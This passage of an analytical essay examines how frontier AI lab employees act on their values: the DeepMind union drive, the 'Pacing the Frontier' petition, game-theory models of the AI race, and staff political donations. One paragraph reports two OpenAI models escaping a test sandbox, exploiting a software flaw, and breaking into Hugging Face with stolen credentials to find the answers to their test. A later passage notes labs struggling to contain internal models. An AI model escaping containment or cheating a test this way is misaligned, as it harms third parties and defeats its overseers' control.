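Bot Mutiny reports that the campaign for a union at DeepMind's London office began after Google dropped its weapons pledge. In a May 2026 ballot of Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98 per cent of those who voted supported asking for recognition. This shows strong agreement among people who had already joined the union, but the union has not published how many members it has there.

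The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the American and Israeli militaries and to restore its old pledge. According to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), they also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. The last demand closely matches Akerlof and Kranton's theory, since it would let employees follow their norms without losing their jobs.

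Winning the ballot would not guarantee any of this. Under British law, an employer that has to recognise a union must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but not over which customers to serve. Steinhorn says DeepMind's management is relying on this limit. The union could bargain over military contracts only if management agreed or its members applied enough pressure.

By 1 December the Central Arbitration Committee had not announced a date for the vote. Organisers hoped that more than half of the 1,200 eligible employees would take part. If exactly half did, 301 votes, about a quarter of those eligible, would be enough to win. DeepMind said it respected employees' right to decide and had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that a change in the law had led Google to let another union,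 Prospect, recruit in its British offices.

The union drive is a poor test of whether staff will give up money for principle, because concern for their own jobs and opposition to military work are both reasons to vote yes. Ending military contracts might slightly reduce the value of their Alphabet shares, but bargaining over pay could make them richer. Employees also told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before automation made researchers easier to replace.

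The resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had supported the union, is clearer evidence. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced its classified deal, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. She told Steinhorn that she had felt too ashamed to work for Google and could no longer find motivation in her daily work.

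Liguori gave up her salary and any unvested shares, although a researcher with her experience could probably find another job. Shame is the kind of discomfort Akerlof and Kranton describe. Her loss of motivation also fits their model, since people who no longer feel they belong tend to make less effort. But one resignation cannot show how many colleagues felt the same and stayed.

### How identity can favour the employer

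Akerlof and Kranton's 2005 paper mostly concerns the opposite effect, in which identity ties people to their organisation. They call a worker who shares the organisation's aims an "insider". She feels bad when she falls short of its expectations, so the organisation can pay her less for the same effort. Their main example is the American military academy at West Point, which uses uniforms, haircuts and ceremonies to turn recruits into soldiers. AI labs have no such rituals, but a mission to benefit humanity can have a similar effect. A researcher who sees herself mainly as part of that mission may accept a Pentagon contract as necessary for staying at the frontier.

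Employees who are attached to a company can still dissent if its leaders abandon what they taught staff to value. One DeepMind employee recalled that when they joined, the company "made a big deal about the principles, the red lines", according to Bot Mutiny. Employees who took those principles seriously had more reason to feel betrayed in 2025 than colleagues who had never cared about them. The organisers want Google to keep its earlier promise, so their campaign may reflect loyalty to the old DeepMind as well as to their profession.

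Hiring affects which professional identities exist inside a lab. Suppose 400 of 1,000 qualified researchers object to military work. If half of the objectors refuse to apply to a lab with a Pentagon contract and everyone else applies, objectors make up 200 of 800 applicants, or 25 per cent instead of 40. Even if the lab hired at random from these applicants, it could end up with a workforce more willing to do military work than the profession as a whole. Since February 2025, people joining Google have been able to see that its weapons pledge is gone, which could help explain why so few of its employees signed in 2026.

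Selection also complicates the evidence of sincere belief. Employees who say they believe in a lab's mission may have held that belief long before they owned any shares. In that case, their pay did not cause their agreement with the company, but their agreement is weak evidence that the company is right, because people who disagreed went elsewhere.

Others may change their minds after joining. A person who earns millions from work she once doubted has a strong motive to conclude that the work is good. The psychologist Leon Festinger called the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs "cognitive dissonance", and argued that people often reduce it by changing one of the beliefs.

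His best-known experiment, published with James Carlsmith in 1959, complicates this account of high pay. Students did a very dull task, and the experimenters then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Afterwards the students rated their enjoyment of the task from −5 to 5. Those paid $1 gave it an average of 1.35, while those paid $20 gave it −0.05, close to the −0.45 from students who had told no lie. The students paid $20 could explain the lie by the money, but those paid $1 needed another reason and apparently decided that the task was not so bad.

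By this logic, researchers who admit that they work for the money have little need to persuade themselves that the work is good. Someone who thinks of herself as a scientist serving humanity has more need to, because "I did it for the money" conflicts with her self-image. A strong professional identity could therefore lead one researcher to resign over a military contract and another to convince herself that the contract is harmless. But findings from an afternoon with a dull task may not apply to a career, and nobody has run a comparable test at a frontier lab.

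### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Some critics go further and argue that a company can behave irresponsibly even if all its employees are responsible. Their first reason is that shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however much harm the company does to others.

Suppose a lab worth $300 billion can release a new system early, with a 2 per cent chance of an accident that would bankrupt it and cause $5 trillion of damage to other people. If it waits for more tests, there is a 5 per cent chance that a competitor drives it out of business. Early release costs shareholders $6 billion on average, and waiting costs them $15 billion, so a company guided only by money would release the system early. If everyone's losses are counted, early release costs $106 billion on average, making it much worse than waiting.

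Every employee might prefer to delay the release and still help with it. The lab may have attracted few people inclined to object, and the small team that understands the danger may be unable to share its findings. Each engineer may also think refusing is pointless because a colleague would do the work instead. If ten engineers could each complete the final step, they could stop the release by all refusing. But one refusal would delay it by only a week, and each of them may think a week isn't worth her job.

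This can happen without any executive planning it. Companies that avoid internal arguments may grow faster, and others may copy how they hire and organise their staff.

On this argument, an individual right to refuse projects, one of the DeepMind organisers' demands, would probably protect employees' consciences better than it would restrain the company. If 10 per cent of staff declined military work, managers could assign it to the other 90 per cent. An ethics body with the power to cancel projects could prevent this.

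One reply is that a refusal usually achieves something. Managers tend to give a task to the most capable person, so her replacement will probably be slower or less skilled. The Maven campaign also shows that employees can overcome the problem by acting together, at least when the contract is small. And leaders do not always put money first, since Anthropic's refusal risked its Pentagon revenue and its business with military contractors.

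Employees may also have a good reason to keep a risky company in business. If their lab is more careful than its competitors, its bankruptcy could leave the field to less careful ones, and its money and reputation could help it win support for better laws. This may be true of one lab, but employees at several labs can find the same reasoning persuasive, and they cannot all work for the most responsible one.

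A simpler explanation for the rarity of protest is that many employees treat their work as a job and have no firm view of where the industry is heading. They care about their families, their colleagues and whether the work is interesting. A lab that doubles its staff every year also hires many people who bring habits from their previous employers. Such employees would rarely protest even if nobody discouraged them.

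Critics who say few employees protest because labs select compliant people can make their argument almost impossible to disprove. If investigators found no policy of hiring such people, a critic could reply that interviewers favor them unconsciously when judging whether a candidate will "fit in". Company records could provide a fairer test by showing whether people who object to military work apply, accept offers and stay at the same rates as everyone else. If they do, selection cannot explain why so few employees protest.

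## The 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. It was the largest joint appeal so far by staff of several frontier labs. Signing may not have conflicted with the employees' financial interests, even though a slowdown could cost people with shares in these companies a lot of money. The signatories asked for less than a slowdown, two of the companies supported them, and a slowdown that applied to every lab might not have reduced the labs' value.

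### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of three short paragraphs, notes that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, progress could become too fast for people to understand or control. Governments and industry might then need to slow development, but no company or country wants to slow down while its rivals continue, and nobody has built the means for all of them to slow down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

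The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, or say what would justify a slowdown later or what the tools should be. Experts told Nolan that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to every company at once, and a way to verify that each company is complying. Some compared this to nuclear arms control. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

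The petition followed a security incident involving OpenAI's models. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered its systems, according to a letter to OpenAI published by Rep. Casar's office. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nolan reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. Altman said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

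The breach made the request more urgent, but the idea predated it. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause when it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code. On 14 July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body, supervised by the US government, to test models before release.

### Signatures by company

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the evening of 28 July, contains 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. At about the same time, the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided slightly higher counts by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reproduces his figures.

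| Employer | Signatures in the saved copy | Share of all signatures | Trask's calculation | Trask's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 546 of 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 350 of 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 199 of 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not calculated | |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not calculated | |

Trask's rates are rough because LinkedIn counts anyone who lists a company as their employer, which can include contractors and former staff, and misses staff without a profile. It showed 5,567 people at Anthropic in July, although the company employed about 5,300 at the end of September. The possible error at OpenAI is much larger. Roughly 4,000 employees received its stock pay for 2025, and if it still employed that many in July 2026, almost 9 per cent of them would have signed. The company has probably grown since 2025, so the true rate is likely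 to be between 3.3 and 9 per cent. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI may therefore be smaller than it looks.

Trask's figure of 1.9 per cent for Google overstates the rate at DeepMind, because it divides signatories from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business, by the staff of DeepMind alone. The Google signatories make up about 0.1 per cent of Alphabet's whole workforce.

Trask also counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name. This would count mentions in the comments as well as in the list of signatories, which may explain part of the difference between his counts and those in the saved copy.

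By any measure, most employees did not sign, including about nine in ten at Anthropic. In OpenAI's 2023 revolt, by contrast, 96.5 per cent of staff signed. Not signing would not have made anyone at Anthropic stand out, so fear of standing out is a poor explanation for the signatures there. But some non-signers may not have been invited. thezvi thought the organisers had focused on senior people, who signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues.

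The petition grew slowly after publication. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, later put the total at about 1,337, which means about 85 per cent had signed by the end of the first day. By contrast, the number of signatures on "We Will Not Be Divided" more than quadrupled in the weeks after it became public. If a cascade helped the July petition, it happened mostly inside the companies, before outsiders could see the count.

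### Staff advocacy or company policy

Anthropic endorsed the petition and pointed to its own June research on AI that improves itself. Amodei signed it with at least four other co-founders: Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. In February, the company had dropped a promise to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Kaplan said at the time that stopping alone would not help anyone if rivals carried on, which is also the petition's reasoning.

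OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed. The company wrote that the world might one day "need to pace the rate of AI advancement" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. The day after publication, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credits OpenAI's researchers specifically. Neither account identifies who asked for which words, so it is unclear whether researchers were advocating on their own initiative or the company was lobbying by editing a text for its staff to sign.

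Staff at Meta, including its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed against the stated views of their chief executive. Semafor reported that on the day the petition came out, Zuckerberg argued that the way to make superintelligence safe was to give many people access to it, and said he was surprised that the debate was "so filled with doom". Google was somewhere in between. Its official account was silent at first, according to Huxiu's Chinese article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), but Hassabis had already suggested a regulator and DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed.

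The petition mixed staff advocacy with company policy, and the mix varied by employer. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, while Meta employees who signed were contradicting theirs. The petition made no demands of any employer, so managers had little reason to punish anyone for signing. This may be why only 24 per cent of signatories withheld their names, compared with about half of the early signatories of the February letter on military use.

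Company support does not show that leaders directed the campaign. Researchers at OpenAI had been pressing for more regulation for some time, and executives may have adopted a position that their staff already held. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Altman was still warning senators about rules that would slow American companies down. His public position changed in the following 14 months, and pressure from staff, the breach and growing competition are all plausible causes.

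### How a slowdown would affect the value of the labs

Much of the labs' value rests on expected growth, which a slowdown would postpone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the labs take 18 months when they race and 69 months under a common rule. If investors discount future profits by 10 per cent a year, a 51-month delay reduces the present value of those profits by a third. On this arithmetic, an employee with $4 million in shares would lose about $1.3 million. Selling her shares and buying an index fund would protect her only partly, since Axios estimates that about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on optimism about AI.

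But shareholders can also lose from a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Spending more on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first but leaves less for safety, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it. As more firms join the race, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed.

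A hypothetical case with two equal labs competing for a $1 trillion prize shows why both might want a rule that neither would follow alone. If both race, the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize is 20 per cent. If only one races, the chance is 12 per cent, and that lab has an 80 per cent chance of finishing first. If both slow down, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 per cent. The table gives the first lab's expected winnings.

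| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| First lab races | $400 billion | $704 billion |
| First lab slows down | $176 billion | $475 billion |

The first lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the rival is in the same position. So both race and expect $400 billion each, although a binding agreement would give each $475 billion. An employee who owns 0.001 per cent of the first lab holds a stake with an expected value of $4 million if both labs race, $4.75 million under an agreement, and $1.76 million if her lab slows down alone. Her shares give her a reason to support a coordinated slowdown and oppose a unilateral one, which is the distinction the signatories drew.

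These figures do not include the cost of delay. If waiting reduced the prize by a third, the agreement would be worth only about $317 billion to each lab, and both would be better off racing. Whether a slowdown pays depends on how dangerous the race is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out a more general condition for two firms that care only about profit. AI safety improves at a fixed speed *g*, expressed as a fraction of the fastest speed at which the firms can develop AI. If their most capable system gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Let *m* be the rate at which each firm's profits grow when both race. They do better by keeping pace with safety together than by racing together if the effective rate of disaster from racing is greater than

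(1 − *g*) × *m*.

If racing makes profits grow by 10 per cent a year and safety can keep up with half the maximum speed, the threshold is 5 per cent a year. Above the threshold, one firm may still be tempted to pull ahead. In the model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. In an intermediate range either can be stable, so firms' expectations of each other matter. John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a related reason for signing, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

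Financial motives are therefore hard to separate from beliefs about the race in this case. An employee who thinks the race is harmless has a financial reason to oppose any slowdown, but an employee who thinks it could well destroy her company has a financial reason to support a coordinated slowdown. She would still need to be confident that rivals would comply. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems from each other, as the labs do.

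The Chicago economists find that beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet, because a firm that dropped out would still suffer any catastrophe its rivals caused. This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that firms may support regulation because shared constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

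One company can do more in his model than in Gan's. In the Chicago model, a firm that credibly commits to more caution leads its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that rivals match only part of a lab's slowdown, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Neither model uses measurements of actual labs. Gan takes his main assumption, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a forecasting group's scenario and treats it as the top of a range.

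A reputation for caution could also be valuable. Anthropic went public less than four months after the petition, and support for modest safeguards might have reassured regulators and investors at little immediate cost.

### Accusations of regulatory capture and marketing

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its regulators. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a September column, gives the example of American airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major carrier in 40 years. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) summarises the same column with a demand that companies stop treating antitrust law as an obstacle so that they can "form a cartel". The comparison has some force because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown might do that. Two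 signatories, Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, named antitrust law as an obstacle to coordination.

Huxiu reported a more specific suspicion among academics and industry insiders, that leading labs were trying to change the rules because they had fallen behind. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone could download and modify, had just matched the best American systems. The article's summary does not name the people who raised this suspicion.

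In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) makes a fuller case against Amodei's September essay on pacing, which developed the petition's idea. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public. A slowdown that starts while one company leads tends to preserve its lead. Karpf thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned, but "not worried enough to delay going public".

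O'Callahan (2026), a senior software engineer at Google, replied to such charges in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* two days after the petition appeared. He wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that every signatory he knew was sincere. He suspected that some people prefer to look for hidden motives because they would find it disturbing if the signatories meant what they wrote. His account is only modest evidence of the signatories' sincerity, since he was defending himself and his friends.

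The list of signatories gives better reasons to doubt a plot to exclude competitors. It includes staff of young companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, which would suffer if new rules favoured established labs. Some signatories shared the critics' worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" and wrote that he was firmly opposed to regulatory capture. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands, and hoped that early work would produce a better design. OpenAI had also signed a letter supporting openly downloadable models a few days earlier, which a company trying to shut out small rivals would be unlikely to do.

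Even a sincere petition could later lead to rules that protect frontier AI companies. Officials who design the tools will need advice from people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for these companies.

The accusation of marketing rests on the petition's premise that AI may soon automate its own development, which could sound to an investor like a promise of rapid growth. However, the petition also drew attention to the labs' failures of control a week after OpenAI admitted to a serious one. An advertisement would also be unlikely to include the comment by Swante Scholz of Google, who feared that his company was making catastrophe more likely by contributing to the race.

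The government's later response did not give the labs a slowdown or legal protection from competition. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that provides for safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

### What the signatories believed

By the end of the first day, 70 signatories had published comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI was perhaps the most alarmed. He compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and thought survival depended on slowing it. David Clyde, who works on the early training of OpenAI's models, said he was afraid of every future he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

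Other signatories were much calmer. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta expected AI to turn out well but considered the chance of catastrophe high enough to prepare for. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. The signatories made the same request despite disagreeing about how much danger AI poses and whether a slowdown will be necessary.

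Safety researchers have a professional reason to favour a slowdown, since it would probably bring their teams more money and attention. That reason doesn't apply to people who work on making models more capable, but several of them also signed. At Anthropic, Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the models were doing more of this work every month and that he did not know where the acceleration would end. Penington wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

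The comments are a selective source, because only about 6 per cent of signatories had left one, and those who did knew that journalists and their own managers would read it. But the comments are varied and some criticise employers, so a communications department is unlikely to have written them.

Surveys reach people who did not volunteer an opinion. In *The AI expectations gap*, published in October 2026, Anthropic reported that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Far more Anthropic staff therefore expect rapid progress than signed the petition, which suggests that many who accepted its premise did not sign. However, the question was about AI's abilities, not its dangers, and employees who expect rapid progress may simply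 expect their shares to rise in value.

Axios came closer to measuring fear in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These views went against the employees' interest as shareholders, because a model that stays inside the company earns nothing from customers. But Axios did not report how many employees held them, and employees risk much less by holding an opinion than by acting on it.

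### How little a signature cost

Even if a slowdown would have hurt the signatories financially, signing cost them almost nothing. The employee in the earlier example would lose $1.3 million if the labs slowed down. If she gives the petition a 5 per cent chance of leading to a slowdown, and credits herself with an equal share of the influence of all 1,134 signatories, her expected loss from signing is about $59. Employees whose company had endorsed the petition had little reason to fear retaliation, and they may have pleased a chief executive who had also signed it.

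The wording also made the petition easier to sign, since a person could do so without believing that AI threatens human survival or accepting any particular limit on their own work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns that AI could cause human extinction, complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" could refer either to today's security problems or to the end of humanity. thezvi, who supported the petition, agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought the organisers had chosen it to attract more signatories.

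A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone would sacrifice money for safety, although it may be an honest statement of opinion. The evidence is stronger for a few signatories, such as Todor Markov, Sofia Liguori and Jacob Coxon, who risked or gave up money in other protests.

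## Staff donations to politics and charity

A large political donation costs much more than a signature. Under the earlier assumptions, an employee who signed Pacing the Frontier could expect to lose about $59. In the same month, news came out that an OpenAI engineer had given $200,000 to a group that opposes the political spending of his company's president. Few employees in any industry could afford that. Equity gives staff a reason to want commercial success, but it can also fund campaigns that might limit that success.

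### How shares become donations

To donate to a candidate or a super PAC, an employee usually has to sell shares first, in a tender offer or on the stock market, and pay tax on the gain. If she gives the shares to a charity instead, she avoids that tax. But American law forbids ordinary charities from supporting candidates, so she cannot fund a campaign this way.

Anthropic makes giving to charity more attractive by matching its employees' gifts. Early employees could reportedly pledge up to half of their equity and have the company add three dollars for each dollar they gave. For later recruits, the company matches gifts one to one, up to a quarter of their equity. With $4 million in shares, an early employee could therefore pledge $2 million and direct $8 million to charity, including the match, while a later one could pledge $1 million and direct $2 million. All seven co-founders have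 pledged 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026).

Political giving looks expensive by comparison. If an early employee sells $100,000 of shares, pays 30 per cent in tax and gives the rest to a super PAC, it receives $70,000. If she has not yet reached the limit on matching, charities could receive $400,000 from the same shares. She would have to think that a dollar spent on politics does almost six times as much good as a dollar given to charity to choose the super PAC. Some donors may think so. One Anthropic employee who made a binding pledge of half their equity to charity has since wondered whether it was a mistake, because political gifts might have done more good.

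### OpenAI staff and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that began in 2025 with more than $100 million in promised support. It campaigns against candidates who favour strict regulation of AI, although it says it supports federal rules and opposes only regulation that would stifle innovation. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised $50 million. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that, according to federal records, they had each given $12.5 million.

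Brockman called the gift personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain the company's connection to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Employees were also unhappy that OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield AI companies from liability. OpenAI later stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a stronger one.

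Lovely reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post for staff on 1 June. In the post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It said that it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, and that it did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations. It added that employees, including Brockman, were free to donate as private citizens.

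The post pleased some of the staff who had complained, but Transformer found reasons to doubt that OpenAI and Leading the Future were fully separate. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliate Build American AI, wrote in a text message in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, accused the company of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC.

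Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's. If so, the company's denial of funding was accurate, but it relied on a distinction between the two that a senior person in the network did not make. Employees had reason to worry that politicians would not make it either.

About ten days after the blog post, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the group had become. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement. The New York Times revealed the message on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

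In July, it emerged that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society, gave $200,000 of it. Three colleagues gave $5,000 each. Cerón Uribe said that years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that held companies accountable.

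The Brockmans had given about 116 times as much as these seven people together. By the end of June, Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million and Guardrails Alliance about $742,000. But supporters of regulation had other sources of money and outspent their opponents in one important race. Fearn reports that Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's main AI safety law, ran for Congress with more than $19 million of outside support. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him, and he narrowly lost.

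The gifts to Guardrails Alliance went against the donors' financial interest, because they gave up the money and stricter rules might also have reduced the value of their OpenAI shares. Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000 in total to super PACs and candidates, more than a quarter of the average OpenAI stock grant for 2025. Unless he expected a large personal reward, he must have had other motives worth roughly that much to him. A $5,000 gift is a third of 1 per cent of the average grant, so it is much weaker evidence of such motives, though it still costs far more than signing a petition.

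### Why Brockman stopped giving

According to Lovely's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down. His message partly supports this, since he addressed it to staff about a month after they confronted Lehane. He also mentioned the effect on "people here". Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, but it had an interest in claiming a victory.

The employees' donations are a less likely cause than their complaints, because the donations became public a month after Brockman's message. At least two of the donors had given by the end of June, but he may not have known. Some of the outside criticism also came too late to be a cause. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a letter in which about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to reject the group's money. They published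 the letter only around September.

Other public pressure was already strong in June. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported on 17 June that the QuitGPT boycott campaign claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel ChatGPT. Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, so the boycotters were objecting to more than his views on AI. A boycott threatens revenue, which gives executives a reason to back down even if their staff are content.

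Brockman may have been hesitating before any of this. Leading the Future had expected the second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but it had not arrived by the May meeting. In an interview that month, Brockman said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The delay could reflect that disagreement or an ordinary reason, such as the time needed to arrange the cash.

Staff pressure and public criticism also reinforced each other. Brockman wrote that the group "keeps reflecting on the company", which is a complaint about OpenAI's reputation as well as its morale. Employees had to defend the donations when talking to friends and officials, so outside criticism gave them more reason to complain. Their complaints probably contributed to his decision, but the sequence of events doesn't show that they would have been enough alone.

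OpenAI's position then moved closer to that of its dissenting donors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called in September for mandatory national safety requirements. Even Leading the Future had by then endorsed the New York law that Bores helped write. Employees who funded Guardrails Alliance in June were opposing OpenAI's president, but by autumn they were asking for something close to the company's official policy.

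### Anthropic staff in the 2026 elections

Anthropic's employees and executives have mostly supported the same side. Public First is a political committee that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for April to June lists eight donors, all of whom worked at frontier labs.

| Donor | Employer | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 4 May | $1,000,000 |
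| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | 8 June | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | 8 June | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | 10 June | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | 11 June | $500,000 |
| Dillon Bowen | OpenAI | 13 June | $5,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | Anthropic | 22 June | $5,000 |

These eight people supplied all but $250 of the $3.41 million the committee raised in those three months. Five of them gave $2.4 million within four days in June. They may have coordinated, or all been responding to Bores's approaching primary. Joseph signed Pacing the Frontier the following month, but his $250,000 donation is much better evidence than his signature that he takes the danger seriously.

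Transformer's *Anthropic*, a tracker based on federal records, put Anthropic employees' gifts to AI-related political groups and candidates at $5.29 million by October. Five people, including Amodei, gave about three-quarters of that. The company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a related non-profit, but Anthropic (2026) says the group is not allowed to use the money to influence elections.

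Smaller donors mostly gave directly to candidates, who can spend the money as they choose. Federal law limits these gifts to $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across a primary and general election. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March, an average of over $12,500 each. That implies about 70 donors in a company of several thousand people. OpenAI employees had given more than $300,000.

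Employees at other companies often followed their chief executive's donations, according to a study by Babenko and colleagues, but these 70 or so Anthropic staff gave before Amodei, their chief executive, wrote his $1 million cheque in May. OpenAI's politically active staff gave nothing to match Brockman's donations and supported the other side, according to federal records that Mission Local examined. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told the outlet that such workers had strong opinions, money to give and presumably job security.

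Someone who wanted to please managers could also have given to AnthroPAC, the company's political committee, which accepts staff contributions of up to $5,000. It received only about 7 per cent of the employee money recorded in the tracker.

The donations are hard to explain as investments. An employee with $100 million in Anthropic shares who gives away $1 million breaks even only if the gift raises the share price by 1 per cent. A rise of that size would add more than $2 billion to the value of the staff's equity alone, which is an implausible result of helping a candidate in one congressional primary. Stricter rules might still favour Anthropic over its competitors, as Karpf argues. But a shareholder who cared only about money would let the company or her colleagues pay for the campaign.

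Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, is a partial exception to the pattern. He gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC (Shultz, 2026, *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*). Shultz points out that Brown's earlier donations did not go to Republicans, and that the change came while Anthropic was trying to improve its relations with the Trump administration. The gift could have served the company's commercial interest, though Brown's politics may also have changed.

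Federal records don't include all staff donations. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) describes donations made to state candidates and committees while Massachusetts lawmakers were considering AI safety rules.

### Whether pledged shares still create a conflict of interest

An employee who has pledged her shares to charity may still want their price to rise, because a higher price means more money for causes she cares about.

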